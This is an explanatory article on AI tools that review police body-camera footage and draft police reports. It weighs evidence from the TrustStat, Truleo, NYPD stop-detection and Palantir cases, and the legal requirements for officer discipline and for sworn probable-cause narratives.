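Researchers on a project with the Los Angeles police treat disagreement about disrespect as information. *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (2024) describes recruiting annotators with contrasting views of the police to label a sample of 1,000 traffic stops. The researchers gave all the annotators the same definitions and examples but tried to keep them from persuading one another. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (2026), which also uses about 1,000 Los Angeles stops, reports that people often want opposite things from the same behavior and that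 their own experience of the justice system strongly shapes what they see as respect.

Developers usually need one correct answer for each video, so they often use the majority's label. Suppose three annotators judge whether the officer was disrespectful in 100 videos. They all agree on 60 and split two to one on the other 40. A model that always matches the majority would score 100%, but it would still disagree with one of the three annotators on 40 videos. If the dissenter is usually the one annotator who has been stopped by the police many times, the perfect score would not show that the model consistently disagrees with people like that annotator.

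An accuracy figure for detecting disrespect means little unless the vendor also says who the annotators were and how often they agreed. Leaving out the videos they disagreed on would raise the figure, because those are the hardest ones. A department can mostly trust an accuracy figure for detecting faces to blur, although it should still ask how many faces the software missed.

### TrustStat in Dallas

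TrustStat, from the company Polis Solutions, is meant to assign the most subjective kind of label. It uses sound, words and images to rate procedural justice, meaning whether an officer is neutral, lets people have their say, earns their trust and shows respect. *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (Dolly, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) compared TrustStat's ratings with those of 66 people: 30 community members, 23 faculty members and graduate students, and 13 Dallas police supervisors. Several Polis employees co-wrote the report, but the National Policing Institute, a research organization, carried out the evaluation.

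Everyone rated the same ten Dallas videos on 18 statements about procedural justice, using a scale from 1 to 7. The human groups' median totals were between 90.5 and 93.0, or about 5 per statement, and TrustStat's was 89.49. There was no statistically significant difference between any of the groups, or between them and the software. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the study and released it in January 2026, describes the software's ratings as closely aligned with the human ones.

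That conclusion is too strong. TrustStat's original scores ran from −0.02 to 0.26, and the researchers stretched them to fit between the human raters' lowest and highest scores before comparing. This forced the two sets of scores into the same range. Similar medians are also weak evidence of agreement on individual videos, because software that ranked the ten encounters in the wrong order could still have a median close to the human one. And a test with only ten videos can easily miss a real difference.

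TrustStat and human raters gave most individual videos similar average scores, but they differed on two videos of people in distress who said little or nothing to the officers. In one, officers dealt with an intoxicated person lying on a sidewalk. TrustStat scored this encounter 17.2 out of 21 for participation, while the three human groups averaged between 11.3 and 11.5. The researchers suggest that the software may be more sensitive to cues of involvement, or that people discount such cues because of tone and context. Either way, a department that sorted its footage by TrustStat's participation score would place this encounter among the good ones.

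The researchers also chose easy footage, picking the ten videos from a set of 100 and excluding violence, noise, poor light, heavy accents, traffic stops and scenes with many people. These exclusions protected the participants and made the ratings simpler, but removed many of the encounters a supervisor would most want to find. No one asked the people in the videos how the officers had treated them. The study is a reasonable first test on calm, clear recordings, but most of the roughly 200,000 videos Dallas records each month are unlike this sample.

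### The same software and trained observers

A second study used TrustStat on footage that trained observers had already coded. In the original experiment, researchers randomly assigned police officers in Virginia Beach to take a de-escalation course immediately or a year later. Observers then watched hundreds of clips without AI and found that trained officers were more likely to start a personal conversation and less likely to keep repeating commands. Trained officers also seemed more empathetic, though that result was marginal.

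*Artificial intelligence in police research* reports that the researchers ran the same clips through TrustStat, which had no information about who had taken the course. The software rated trained officers higher for respect, calmness and tone. These ratings supported the same general conclusion, that the training improved how officers communicated, but did not reproduce any of the three specific findings.

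The ratings of individual clips matched only loosely. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one, the software's respect score had a correlation of −0.38 with repeated commands and 0.22 with empathy. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation the measures have in common, about 14% and 5%. TrustStat's clarity score rose when officers gave more commands and fell when observers noted empathy, so a chief who used it to encourage clarity might end up rewarding officers for giving more commands.

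Loose agreement can be enough to evaluate a training course, because errors on individual clips partly cancel out when researchers average over many of them. A supervisor who acts on one officer's single low score may be acting on such an error. Polis also sold the training, and it refused to explain how TrustStat calculates its scores, citing trade secrets. The researchers recommend such products only as a first pass, to find patterns that people then examine more carefully.

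### What happens when the event is rare

A first pass would have a further problem even if every annotator agreed, because most of the events that supervisors look for are rare. A hypothetical department has 10,000 videos, of which 100 (1%) contain the event. Its software has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the videos with the event, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it leaves unflagged 95% of the videos without it.

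| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The other 495 are false alarms, which outnumber the correct flags because the software wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 videos without a real event and correctly flags 90% of the 100 videos with one. The software classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 videos correctly, an accuracy of about 95%, but software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate because only 1% of the videos show a real event.

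A 15% hit rate may still be worthwhile. A supervisor who picked 585 videos at random would expect to find about six events, while the 585 flagged videos contain 90. But most flags are wrong, which is hard on officers if colleagues treat a flag as an accusation. After dozens of false alarms, the supervisor may also start dismissing real events.

The ten missed events are harder to deal with. If supervisors review only the flagged videos, they will find 90 real events among 585 flags whether the software missed ten events or 500. Checking flags more carefully won't help, because the flagged videos don't show how many events are in the rest. If the department then retrains the software using only the flagged videos, the training data will also leave out the missed events.

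The remedy is for a reviewer to watch a random sample of the unflagged videos. If the reviewer watches *n* videos and finds no events, the true rate of events among the unflagged videos is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This statistical shortcut, called the rule of three, works because a sample of that size would contain no events only about 5% of the time if the rate were 3/*n*.

| Unflagged videos watched, with no events found | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit on misses among 9,415 | Lowest likely sensitivity |
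|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 282 | 24% |
| 300 | 1% | 94 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | 76% |

If the department watches 100 videos and finds no missed events, the software could still be missing three quarters of the events. After 300 videos with no misses, the department can be fairly confident that the software catches about half or more. If the pile contains ten misses, a sample of 1,000 would include one on average. Finding one would raise the upper limit to a little over 40 misses, and the best estimate would be about nine, close to the actual ten.

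Reviewing samples this large for a rare event takes a lot of work, though a department can build one up over a year. The reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged videos mixed together, without knowing which are which. Otherwise they will probably watch the unflagged ones less carefully, and the sample will understate the number of missed events. The limits in the table also assume the reviewers recognize every event they see, which is reasonable for a foot pursuit but much less so for disrespect.

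### Undocumented stops in New York

New York is a real test of this kind of sorting. Its law recognizes four levels of police encounter. At the first two levels, the person is free to leave. The third is a stop, in which officers detain someone. A stop requires reasonable suspicion and a written report. The fourth is an arrest or summons. If an officer labels a stop as a lower-level encounter and files no report, supervisors have little reason to look at it. In 2013 a federal court found the city's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional and appointed a monitor. But even a monitor making a huge effort can review only a couple of thousand videos out of nearly five million a year, according to a Vital City article by the researchers who did the new analysis.

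The current monitor, Mylan Denerstein, gave the court an analysis by Rob Voigt, Nicholas Camp, Dan Sutton and Jennifer Eberhardt in *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026). They trained models to recognize stops from the words in body-camera transcripts. Typical clues included "put your hands", "we stopped you" and "nothing on me".

Legal experts supplied the labels. Those for 1,702 of the encounters came from CUNY ISLG, a City University of New York institute that produced the report *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025). Two retired judges reviewed each encounter, and a third decided if they disagreed about its level, its lawfulness or whether they had enough information. This happened for 8% of the people in the low-level sample and 25% of those in the stop sample. The other 1,156 encounters came from audits by the monitor's team.

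The researchers tested the models on equal numbers of each kind of encounter, so guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 91.0% at telling properly documented stops from low-level encounters. It scored 72.9% at finding unreported stops among recordings that officers had labeled as low-level, and 71.6% at predicting whether the judges considered a stop lawful. Scores were lower on the questions that people also find harder, although the training samples differed too.

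Poor transcripts held the models back. The researchers compared Axon's automatic transcripts with human ones and found about 31 errors per 100 words and very poor separation of speakers. Outside measurements of this commercial product are rare. Its error rate is close to those of the better open models on police audio.

To see whether the model could help auditors, the researchers ranked the 1,156 recordings from the monitor's audits by their probability of being a stop. The monitor's team had already identified 216 of them (18.7%) as unreported stops. Of the 300 recordings ranked highest, 36.3% were unreported stops, about half of the 216. A random 300 would have contained about 56, so the ranking roughly doubled what a reviewer would find in the same time. Denerstein's filing describes this as a quarter of the effort of random sampling, which overstates the saving, because a team reviewing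 at random would have needed only about half of the recordings to find half of the stops.

Camp told Spectrum News that the aim is to focus human judgment rather than replace it. But the 856 recordings ranked below the top 300 still contained about 107 unreported stops, or one for every eight recordings. The researchers think the experts recognized some of these from things a transcript leaves out, such as several officers standing around a person who would not have felt free to leave.

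The hit rate would probably fall if the police used the model on all low-level footage. The judges found an unreported stop in about 3% of the low-level encounters they reviewed, compared with 18.7% in the monitor's sample. If the model caught the same share of unreported stops and wrongly flagged the same share of other encounters, a 3% rate would lower its hit rate from 36% to about 7%.

The researchers are more optimistic and suggest that the top 3% of low-level recordings, or 5,490 a month, could be almost entirely unreported stops. The 3% seems to be a mistake. The model was right about its seven top-ranked recordings, which equal 3% of the 216 stops but only 0.6% of the 1,156 recordings. Applying 0.6% to the 183,000 low-level recordings a month gives about 1,100, and even that estimate relies on only seven recordings. The monitor's team still couldn't watch nearly that many.

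A simpler label worked well in the same study. The researchers searched the transcripts of 1,770 documented consent searches for phrases such as "don't consent" and found them in about 2.7%, or roughly 48 encounters. Officers had recorded about half of these as "consent given". Some of the people may have refused at first and then agreed, so someone has to watch the recordings, but 48 is few enough to review. The search also misses some cases. In a separate set of encounters with human transcripts, the word "consent" came up in six, but the automatic transcripts included it in only four.

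Because the ranking selects for suspicious recordings, it can't show how common unreported stops are. The researchers therefore want the monitor to keep sampling at random and also use the model to find individual cases. Random audits let the monitor follow the problem over time. They found that about 41% of stops lacked the required report in 2024, 31% in the first quarter of 2025 and 27% in the second, and NYPD Monitor's *Monitor's Thirtieth Report* (2026) continues to track the rate. If the auditors had switched to the model's top-ranked recordings halfway through, the measured rate would have jumped even if officers had not changed their behavior.

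## Using AI flags in officer discipline

A wrong label matters more when a department uses it to discipline an officer, who can lose a promotion or a job. Missing an incident also matters, because someone whom an officer insulted or threatened may never learn that the department had a recording of it. Whether departments should use the software in discipline at all depends first on what its scores measure.

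### How Truleo scores an officer

Truleo transcribes body camera audio and scores the text. Nishant Joshi, the police chief in Alameda, California, showed a reporter its assessment of a traffic stop: the officer had shown a "high degree of professionalism", partly by quickly explaining the reason for the stop. Michigan Public's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* adds that the software flags swearing and abusive language by anyone at the scene. Ian Adams, who led an independent trial of the product, told The Denver Post (2024) that a "highly professional" officer uses appropriate language and explains an action, such as a frisk, before taking it. A cruder part of the formula gives officers credit for using more than 25 words to explain something.

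The software also puts a "risk" label on recordings that contain certain words, such as "dead", according to Open Vallejo (2023), a California newsroom. An officer at a fatal crash can hardly avoid saying that word. According to Arnold Ventures, the software scores members of the public too, for gratitude, risk and noncompliance.

Supervisors and chiefs see the results, and some departments also let officers see their own. Joshi uses the tool to clip footage of good work, which he sends to officers with a compliment. He especially likes finding officers who stayed polite while someone swore at them, since supervisors would otherwise rarely hear about it.

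Truleo has chosen to convert recordings to text and analyze that rather than the images. In its press release *Study*, the company claims that converting to text first greatly reduces bias. It also says that it anonymizes everyone except the officer and can redact names and addresses, according to a Gothamist article reposted by the police union NYC PBA. But the company didn't answer when Gothamist asked whether it would redact such details in New York's pilot.

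Leaving out the video protects privacy, but an officer who silently shoves someone then gets no score for the shove. Adding video analysis wouldn't reliably fix this yet. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) describes research in which AI models failed in a quarter of cases to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

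*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* (Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), a civil-liberties evaluation in the *Cardozo Law Review*, is the fullest outside assessment of Truleo's choices. Heydari and colleagues call for independent tests of the claimed benefits, democratic approval before a department uses the tool, and continuing public input afterwards. They worry about privacy risks, but also that police will do too little with the footage. They want to treat it as "civic data" that belongs to the public, so that researchers and oversight bodies could use it too. This would have a large practical effect on discipline, because outsiders can't tell which flags a department ignored if only the department can see them. Arnold Ventures funded both the evaluation and the Arizona trial of Truleo.

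Independent tests of accuracy are still scarce. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) mentions a system for analyzing body-camera audio that two US departments used routinely, although nobody had assessed its accuracy. Without such an assessment, a supervisor can't know what share of the system's flags are likely to be wrong.

### What the Truleo trials measured

Adams and colleagues tested whether officers behave better when software reviews all their footage. They ran preregistered randomized trials with the police in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the findings as "mixed but positive". Substandard professionalism fell significantly in Aurora, and highly professional interactions became more frequent in Richland County.

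The public effect sizes come from an executive summary circulated two years earlier. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports that incidents of profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers over six months. In Richland County, where 180 deputies took part, highly professional behavior rose by 82%. Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, called the results "absolutely conclusive proof" that reviewing all footage improves professionalism.

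It is good but not conclusive evidence of some effect. Both figures are relative, so their importance depends on how common the behavior was to begin with. If 2% of an agency's recordings contained an unprofessional incident, a 57% fall would bring that below 1%. A different outcome also changed in each agency. Adams and colleagues think the setting explains this, since Aurora was under a consent decree (a court-supervised agreement to reform) and probably had more bad behavior to eliminate. That's plausible, but measuring two outcomes in two agencies also gives four chances of finding an effect by luck, and the executive summary left out what happened to unprofessional behavior in Richland County.

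The larger problem is that the professionalism measure seems to be Truleo's own. Some officers told the researchers that they were deliberately doing what the software rewards, so a higher score could reflect better treatment of the public or just longer explanations. Adams wonders whether it matters if there was no real change of heart. It may not matter to a driver at the roadside, who gets an explanation either way. It matters a good deal for discipline, because an officer who has learned how to earn points can score higher than a blunt colleague who treats people just as well.

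The Arizona trial avoids some of this problem by also counting uses of force. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* covers six months in its two city departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. Officers with Truleo were more likely to get high professionalism ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined both departments, but those results were sensitive to correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

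None of these outcomes shows whether a given flag was correct. Monitoring can improve average behavior even if many flags are wrong, just as a speed camera slows traffic even with no film in it. The trials therefore support using the software for coaching and deterrence, but they give a disciplinary board no reason to trust an individual score.

### The cancelled contract in Seattle

Seattle's police hired Truleo in 2021, and in December 2022 the department intended to renew for two more years. On January 23, 2023, a Seattle officer driving 74 mph in a 25 mph zone struck and killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old graduate student. Daniel Auderer, vice president of the police union, evaluated the driver for impairment, then phoned the union's president, Mike Solan. Auderer's body camera recorded his side of the call. He laughed after saying "she is dead", then said the city should "just write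 a check" for $11,000 because she "had limited value".

About two weeks later, Solan learned that the department was using Truleo. He told a radio host that he was "irate", that officers felt "spied on", and that the department ended the contract the day he complained to the chief. The department officially cancelled the contract on February 7. Open Vallejo, which obtained the records, points out that the software could have alerted Auderer's superiors to his call. There is no public evidence that it did, or that Solan knew it might.

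The union also objected on procedural grounds. Solan told GeekWire that the tool violated the accountability process in the officers' labor contract. He has since said that he doesn't oppose Truleo itself but wants the union to negotiate how the department uses it. The department said it had stopped a "limited pilot" because of reactions to news coverage, including privacy concerns from the ACLU of Washington. Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023) reported that the union's objections may have been the bigger factor. According to The Spokesman-Review, the department had spent $220,500 from a discretionary fund on the program after the City Council refused to pay for it.

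Both sides had a reasonable complaint. Officers should know which software is rating them, and secrecy made it easy for the union to portray the tool as spying. Secrecy also removed much of the benefit, since officers can't adjust to reviews they don't know about. But because of the cancellation, nobody outside the call acted on the recording for more than six months. Vallejo, California, had cancelled its own Truleo contract in 2021, after the software allegedly began flagging unprofessional behavior and officers pushed back.

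### From a flag to a sanction

A person eventually found the Auderer recording while collecting files for a public records request. What followed is a useful guide to how much work lies between a suspicious phrase and a sanction. The exact procedure varies between departments, but a serious case generally needs these steps:

| Step | What a person has to decide | What the flag can't establish |
|---|---|---|
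| Flag | Whether to open the recording now or later | Whether the transcript has the right words and speaker |
| Viewing of the whole recording | What happened before and after the flagged moment | Context and tone |
| Supervisor's inquiry | Whether the officer may have broken a rule, and whether coaching would be enough | Which rule applied, and whether there was a good reason |
| Formal investigation | Which witnesses, logs and reports to compare with the recording | What the officer knew at the time |
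| The officer's answer | Whether the explanation is believable | Intent |
| Finding and sanction | Whether the evidence meets the standard of proof, and what penalty fits | How serious the breach was |
| Appeal | Whether the decision holds up before someone new | Whether the process was fair |

Logan Seacrest, a researcher who studies police cameras, warns in A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Is Appearing On Police Body Cameras* that software may flag an officer's sarcastic remark to a partner as a policy violation, because a transcript doesn't capture the shift in tone. His co-author Jillian Snider adds that people also swear when they're joking.

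Auderer told investigators that he had been sarcastically mocking the way a city lawyer would argue to keep a payment low. Watching the whole recording couldn't settle this, because the camera had captured only his half of the conversation. Betts (2024), who directed Seattle's Office of Police Accountability, writes in *Closed Case Summary* that the office interviewed Auderer three times and Solan twice. When investigators asked Solan line by line what he had said to prompt Auderer's remarks, he mostly answered "union speech".

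The investigators also had to work out what Auderer knew. One allegation was bias, and he denied knowing anything about Kandula beyond her approximate age and sex. Dispatch records showed her full name was broadcast over the radio at 8:38 p.m., about an hour before he asked to join the call. He was off duty at home when a detective first contacted him, so the records don't prove he heard it. Software that analyzes only the transcript of his phone call wouldn't flag this issue for investigators.

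By the second interview, in October 2023, Auderer said he remembered the context but couldn't possibly recall the exact words. This supports using the software, because if a flag had brought the call to a supervisor in January, investigators could have questioned both men within days.

The city's inspector general suggested adding the bias complaints, then certified the investigation as thorough, timely and objective. Betts upheld the allegations of unprofessional conduct and bias. A misconduct finding normally requires evidence that the misconduct more likely than not occurred, but Seattle's labor contract sets a higher standard for a dismissal that would make it hard for an officer to find other police work.

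The discipline committee proposed anything from a 30-day suspension to dismissal. Choosing within that range required a judgment about what the department should tolerate. The interim chief, Sue Rahr, fired Auderer in July 2024. FOX 13 Seattle's *Fired Seattle cop claims accountability agencies targeted him over union role* reports that she cited immeasurable damage to public trust, despite the "gallows humor" of the call. Auderer has since claimed that the dismissal was wrongful and retaliatory, Police Magazine reports. A disciplined Seattle officer can appeal to a civil service commission or to an arbitrator, but not both, according to City of Seattle's *Disciplinary Appeals*.

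A single swear word shouldn't trigger this whole process. For most flags, a supervisor can watch the recording, talk to the officer and stop there.

### Palantir software in London

The Metropolitan Police in London uses AI flags for discipline on a much larger scale, without analyzing body-camera speech. In February 2026, it confirmed that software from the US company Palantir was analyzing staff sickness and absence data for signs of misconduct. Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct* (2026) adds that the software combines facts that may look innocuous separately, such as a change in an officer's finances and a search of files unrelated to their cases.

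That April, the Metropolitan Police published the results of one week of activity based on the pilot and other technology:

| Suspected problem | What the force did |
|---|---|
| Serious corruption and crime | Arrested two officers, suspended two others |
| Abuse of the shift-rostering system | Began assessing 98 officers for misconduct, sent about 500 prevention notices |
| Breaches of the hybrid working policy | Began assessing 42 senior leaders for misconduct |
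| Undeclared membership of the Freemasons | Opened 12 gross misconduct investigations, sent 30 prevention notices |

The force says that automation supports its staff "rather than replacing professional judgement". This seems at least partly true, since the force arrested some people, investigated others and only warned the rest. Roster and attendance records are also firmer evidence than a score for respect, because they show whether an officer claimed a shift. But somebody still has to find out the reason for a suspicious pattern. A senior officer who rarely entered a police building might have been avoiding work, or might have spent those weeks in court.

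The 30 notices about the Freemasons are harder to defend, because the force describes the suspected membership as "uncorroborated". Although a prevention notice is milder than a misconduct charge, it goes to a named officer, and if it later affects a promotion or a posting, the force will have penalized someone on a suspicion it couldn't confirm. The April statement also omits the number of alerts that staff reviewed and dismissed, which would be the best evidence that professional judgment was affecting outcomes.

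The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents more than 30,000 officers, said nobody had told it about the plans. It objected to "automated suspicion", advised members to be extremely careful about carrying work devices off duty, and considered a legal claim under the right to private life, according to Help Net Security's *Met Police face criticism for using AI* (2026). Adshead (2026), in *Met Palantir pilot*, examined the force's own data protection assessment and found gaps in transparency and staff consultation. Seattle had faced much the same complaint three years earlier. London's mayor has also blocked a £50 million Palantir contract with the force, and by June 9 the company was planning to sue, according to press reports cited by the London Assembly.

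At least one case has ended in a sanction. The force dismissed James Deller, the head of its volunteer officers, after an accelerated misconduct hearing. Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe* reports that investigators used Palantir's software and monitoring of work devices to discover that he had photographed a woman's intimate images with his police phone. She had sent them to his personal phone in a form designed to disappear after one viewing. No one needed to argue about what a risk score meant, because the software led investigators to conduct that was simple to describe and could be proved from a device.

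### Why a person should make the decision

Before being dismissed for misconduct, an officer should get a fair hearing from someone who can change their mind. A score that software calculated before the officer spoke can't take the officer's answer into account. The Metropolitan Police's *Accelerated Misconduct Hearing Finding and Outcome* (2026) describes a July 2026 hearing, which has no known link to the Palantir pilot. The officer attended, and the chair read the papers in advance, watched both the edited and unedited footage, and confirmed that the officer had received the required notices.

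A current language model could read the officer's answer and write a fluent decision, but the written reasons might not be what produced the result, and no one could question the model about them under oath. An appeal depends on showing that the person who decided misunderstood a fact or applied the wrong rule. The officer also needs to be able to challenge the evidence, which is easy with a recording and very hard with a secret formula like TrustStat's.

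The objection is that human discipline has often failed. Supervisors like their officers, depend on them and may have trained them. Unions can block reforms. Seattle's current police contract, which runs through 2027, still delays accountability measures that the City Council approved in 2017, according to Axios' *Seattle police contract leaves accountability gaps* (2026). A seven-step procedure protects nobody if a sergeant quietly declines to start it. Software applies the same formula to the chief's favorite as to a recruit, and some officers in the Adams trials liked it for that impartiality.

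This is a strong argument for letting software search the footage, but it is weaker than it sounds as an argument that software treats officers equally. A formula triggered by the word "dead" will flag a crash investigator far more often than an officer who works in schools, even if both behave perfectly. Transcription errors will affect officers more when the software handles their accents or working conditions badly. The software also can't review incidents that officers didn't record.

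Participants in a British workshop raised that last problem. The workshop, described in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026), brought together 15 police, 11 community representatives and four academics. Four of the five groups that rated AI review of footage for misconduct called it a medium risk, and the fifth put it between low and medium. Participants liked that it added accountability without replacing an existing human process, but noted that bad officers in particular may switch their cameras off. They feared that supervisors wouldn't have time to review the footage properly and would rely on the AI instead. Most participants already worked on racial disparities in policing or on police technology, so their views may not be typical.

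If supervisors fail to look for misconduct or act on it, a department can require them to account for what they do with each flag. Their failure doesn't justify letting software decide the penalty, because officers who had a good explanation could then be punished on the basis of a score.

### Limiting the supervisor in both directions

One workable compromise is to bar supervisors from disciplining an officer on the basis of an AI flag alone, and to require written reasons when they dismiss a serious flag. This protects officers from software errors and the public from supervisors who would rather ignore possible misconduct.

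Under the first rule, a flag is only a reason to review a recording, but the recording can still be enough to prove misconduct once a person has watched it and heard the officer's answer. The rule should also cover informal penalties, such as a transfer, a lost promotion or a warning notice, or departments will use those instead. Ideally, the supervisor would watch the relevant minutes before seeing which label the software chose, so that the label doesn't influence their judgment.

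The second rule needs a list of serious flags, written before anyone knows whom it will affect. Threats, slurs and unreported force are obvious candidates. The reasons also have to be specific enough for another person to check. Instead of "Reviewed, no issue", which could describe any recording, a reviewer could write "the officer was reading the suspect's text message aloud", which someone else can check in a minute.

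The workload seems manageable if the list is short. Suppose a department gets 40 serious flags a month, of which six are correct. If supervisors spend 15 minutes reviewing the footage for each flag, that takes ten hours. Spending five minutes writing reasons for each of the 34 incorrect flags takes almost three more. With 400 flags a month, the same work would take about 130 hours, and supervisors would probably start pasting in the same sentence each time. A department with that many flags should narrow its list or get better software before it punishes supervisors for careless reasons.

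If dismissed flags stay in an officer's file and feed a risk score, an officer with 20 false alarms can look dangerous even though a supervisor cleared every one. But if the department deletes them, it can't notice that a sergeant has dismissed 20 similar flags about a friend. The department could keep the dismissals under the supervisor's name, leave them out of the officer's score, and have someone from outside the chain of command rewatch a sample of the flagged videos.

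## Who decides on an arrest, and why the law asks for a person

A person who is arrested loses their freedom before a hearing, while a police officer accused of misconduct gets a hearing before losing a job. A judge may review the arrest a day later by reading a page or two that the arresting officer wrote. Software can now write most of that text, but a person still has to swear to it.

### Facts that someone can swear to

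The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a warrant only on probable cause "supported by Oath or affirmation". An officer who wants a warrant therefore signs a sworn affidavit, and a judge decides whether the facts in it establish probable cause. Officers can often arrest people without a warrant, but they still need probable cause, and a judge or magistrate must normally review the arrest within 48 hours. The suspect has no constitutional right to cross-examine anyone at that review, so the decision depends heavily on the officer's written narrative.

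Probable cause is a much lower bar than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the Supreme Court has declined to define it as a percentage, but it does require facts. "He assaulted his brother" is only a conclusion, while "The brother had a fresh cut above his eye and told me that the suspect hit him with a bottle" gives a judge facts to weigh and shows how the officer learned them. A defense lawyer can later ask how fresh the cut looked and who else was in the room.

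The officer's affidavit can rely on information from a witness, a colleague or a laboratory, as long as the judge can tell where it came from and how far to trust it. An anonymous tip usually isn't enough unless the police confirm it, because nobody can judge the caller's honesty. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) argues that a facial recognition match is similar to an anonymous tip and can't establish probable cause by itself. The comparison is fair in that nobody can question either the caller or the software, but researchers can measure how often the software is wrong, which they can't do for the caller.

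A known error rate might not be enough, though. Suppose a program correctly predicts that 60% of the rental cars on a certain road at 3 a.m. carry drugs, so an officer who searched one would probably find some. Courts presented with such figures have consistently found them too general to justify suspicion of an individual, according to *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*. The 60% applies equally to a smuggler and to a nurse driving home, and nothing the nurse did contributed to it. Legal scholars have argued about this for decades, because an eyewitness's account is also only probably true. More accurate predictions will make the courts' position harder to defend.

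British law has a similar requirement. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), a case from Northern Ireland, the House of Lords held that the arresting officer must personally hold the suspicion behind an arrest, and that an order from a superior isn't enough. A briefing can supply the grounds, so an AI output presumably could too, but the officer has to consider the information and have good reason to believe it.

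The officer's own perceptions matter even more after a use of force, because US courts judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer at the scene. The Independent's *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns* describes an immigration agent in the Chicago area who gave ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asked it to write the narrative for a use-of-force report. US District Judge Sara Ellis, who saw this on body-camera video, wrote that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports were inaccurate. Ian Adams called it a "nightmare scenario", because a court needs that particular officer's thoughts and the agent had asked the software to make them up.

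### How one sentence travels through a case

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, wrote the first law review article on AI-assisted police reports. According to Resch, Ferguson coined the term "generative suspicion" in *Generative Suspicion* to describe how these reports threaten criminal investigations by putting a model's plausible text where verified evidence should be.

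If nobody had caught the sentence in the Australian test about a hidden firearm and threats to a woman's life, and it had gone into a real US case, the judge at the first hearing might have set a higher bail or kept the suspect in jail. The prosecutor might have chosen a more serious charge, and the defense lawyer would have negotiated a plea with that charge in mind. A judge could have read it again at sentencing. Ferguson says in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that in lower-level cases, police reports can even be the basis for revoking someone's probation years later.

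The order of events can decide whether a search was legal. An officer who sees a bulge that looks like a gun during a lawful stop can usually frisk the person, but one who frisks first and then feels the bulge may have broken the law. If nobody mentioned the bulge aloud, a language model working from audio can't determine which came first, and either version would read naturally. Mary Fan raises this problem in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, in her review of Ferguson's article. She also notes that details a model adds from common patterns could hide a lack of probable cause.

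Draft One's setup may add to that risk. Resch notes that the officer chooses one of 12 preset crime types before the software writes the narrative. If the officer selects assault, that choice may lead the model to write something that resembles a typical assault report, and assault reports often contain threats. No published test seems to have measured this effect. A department could easily measure it by running the same transcript under two crime types and comparing the drafts.

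Ferguson also argues that paperwork discourages unnecessary arrests, because an officer who dreads writing the report has a reason to let a minor matter go. Faster reports would weaken this check. The effect may be small, since the Manchester trial found no overall time saving. But an officer deciding whether to arrest someone will respond to how long they expect the report to take, and many officers think the tool is fast. Easier paperwork could also encourage officers to document stops they would otherwise leave unreported.

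Fan objects that police reports were formulaic long before AI. Officers have always copied stock phrases from one report to the next, changing the names and dates. Ferguson accepts this but maintains that it matters who writes the first version. The difference is real, though easy to exaggerate. An officer who pastes in "bloodshot, watery eyes" may be lazy or even lying, but chose to make that claim, whereas the same phrase in an AI draft can stay in the report because the officer didn't delete it.

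Axon's president, Josh Isner, said the report has to be "the officer's own report at the end of the day", according to *How AI is being used in police stations to help draft reports* (Duffy and Williams, 2025). Ferguson told Duffy and Williams that reports are an "accountability mechanism" in which the police justify their use of power. Isner and Ferguson mainly disagree about whether reviewing a draft is enough to make it the officer's own.

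Resch reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, stopped accepting narratives produced with AI in September 2024. They had found a Draft One report that placed an officer at a scene where that officer had not been, and they warned that the consequences would be "devastating" if an officer testified to such an error.

### The two orders in Maricopa County

Commissioner Daniel Fenzel's orders, which drew national attention in November 2026, are an early test of whether a judge will accept an AI-drafted report as the officer's own.

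In the drunk-driving case, the trooper's narrative described a car going over 100 mph in a 65 mph zone and driving on the median shoulder, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. The driver's breath smelled of alcohol, his eyes were red and watery, and he showed all six signs of intoxication on an eye-movement test. There were open containers on the passenger floorboard. A judge would normally have little trouble finding probable cause on those facts.

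But the trooper had disclosed using Truleo without attaching the original account, so Fenzel was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. The officer's signature was one of his examples of what he couldn't attribute.

The smell of alcohol, the red eyes and the six signs in the narrative appear in many drunk-driving reports. A trooper who observed all of them would list them, but a language model would also be likely to write them if its input included little more than the fact that the arrest was for drunk driving. Without the trooper's original words, the commissioner couldn't rule out that the model had supplied these details.

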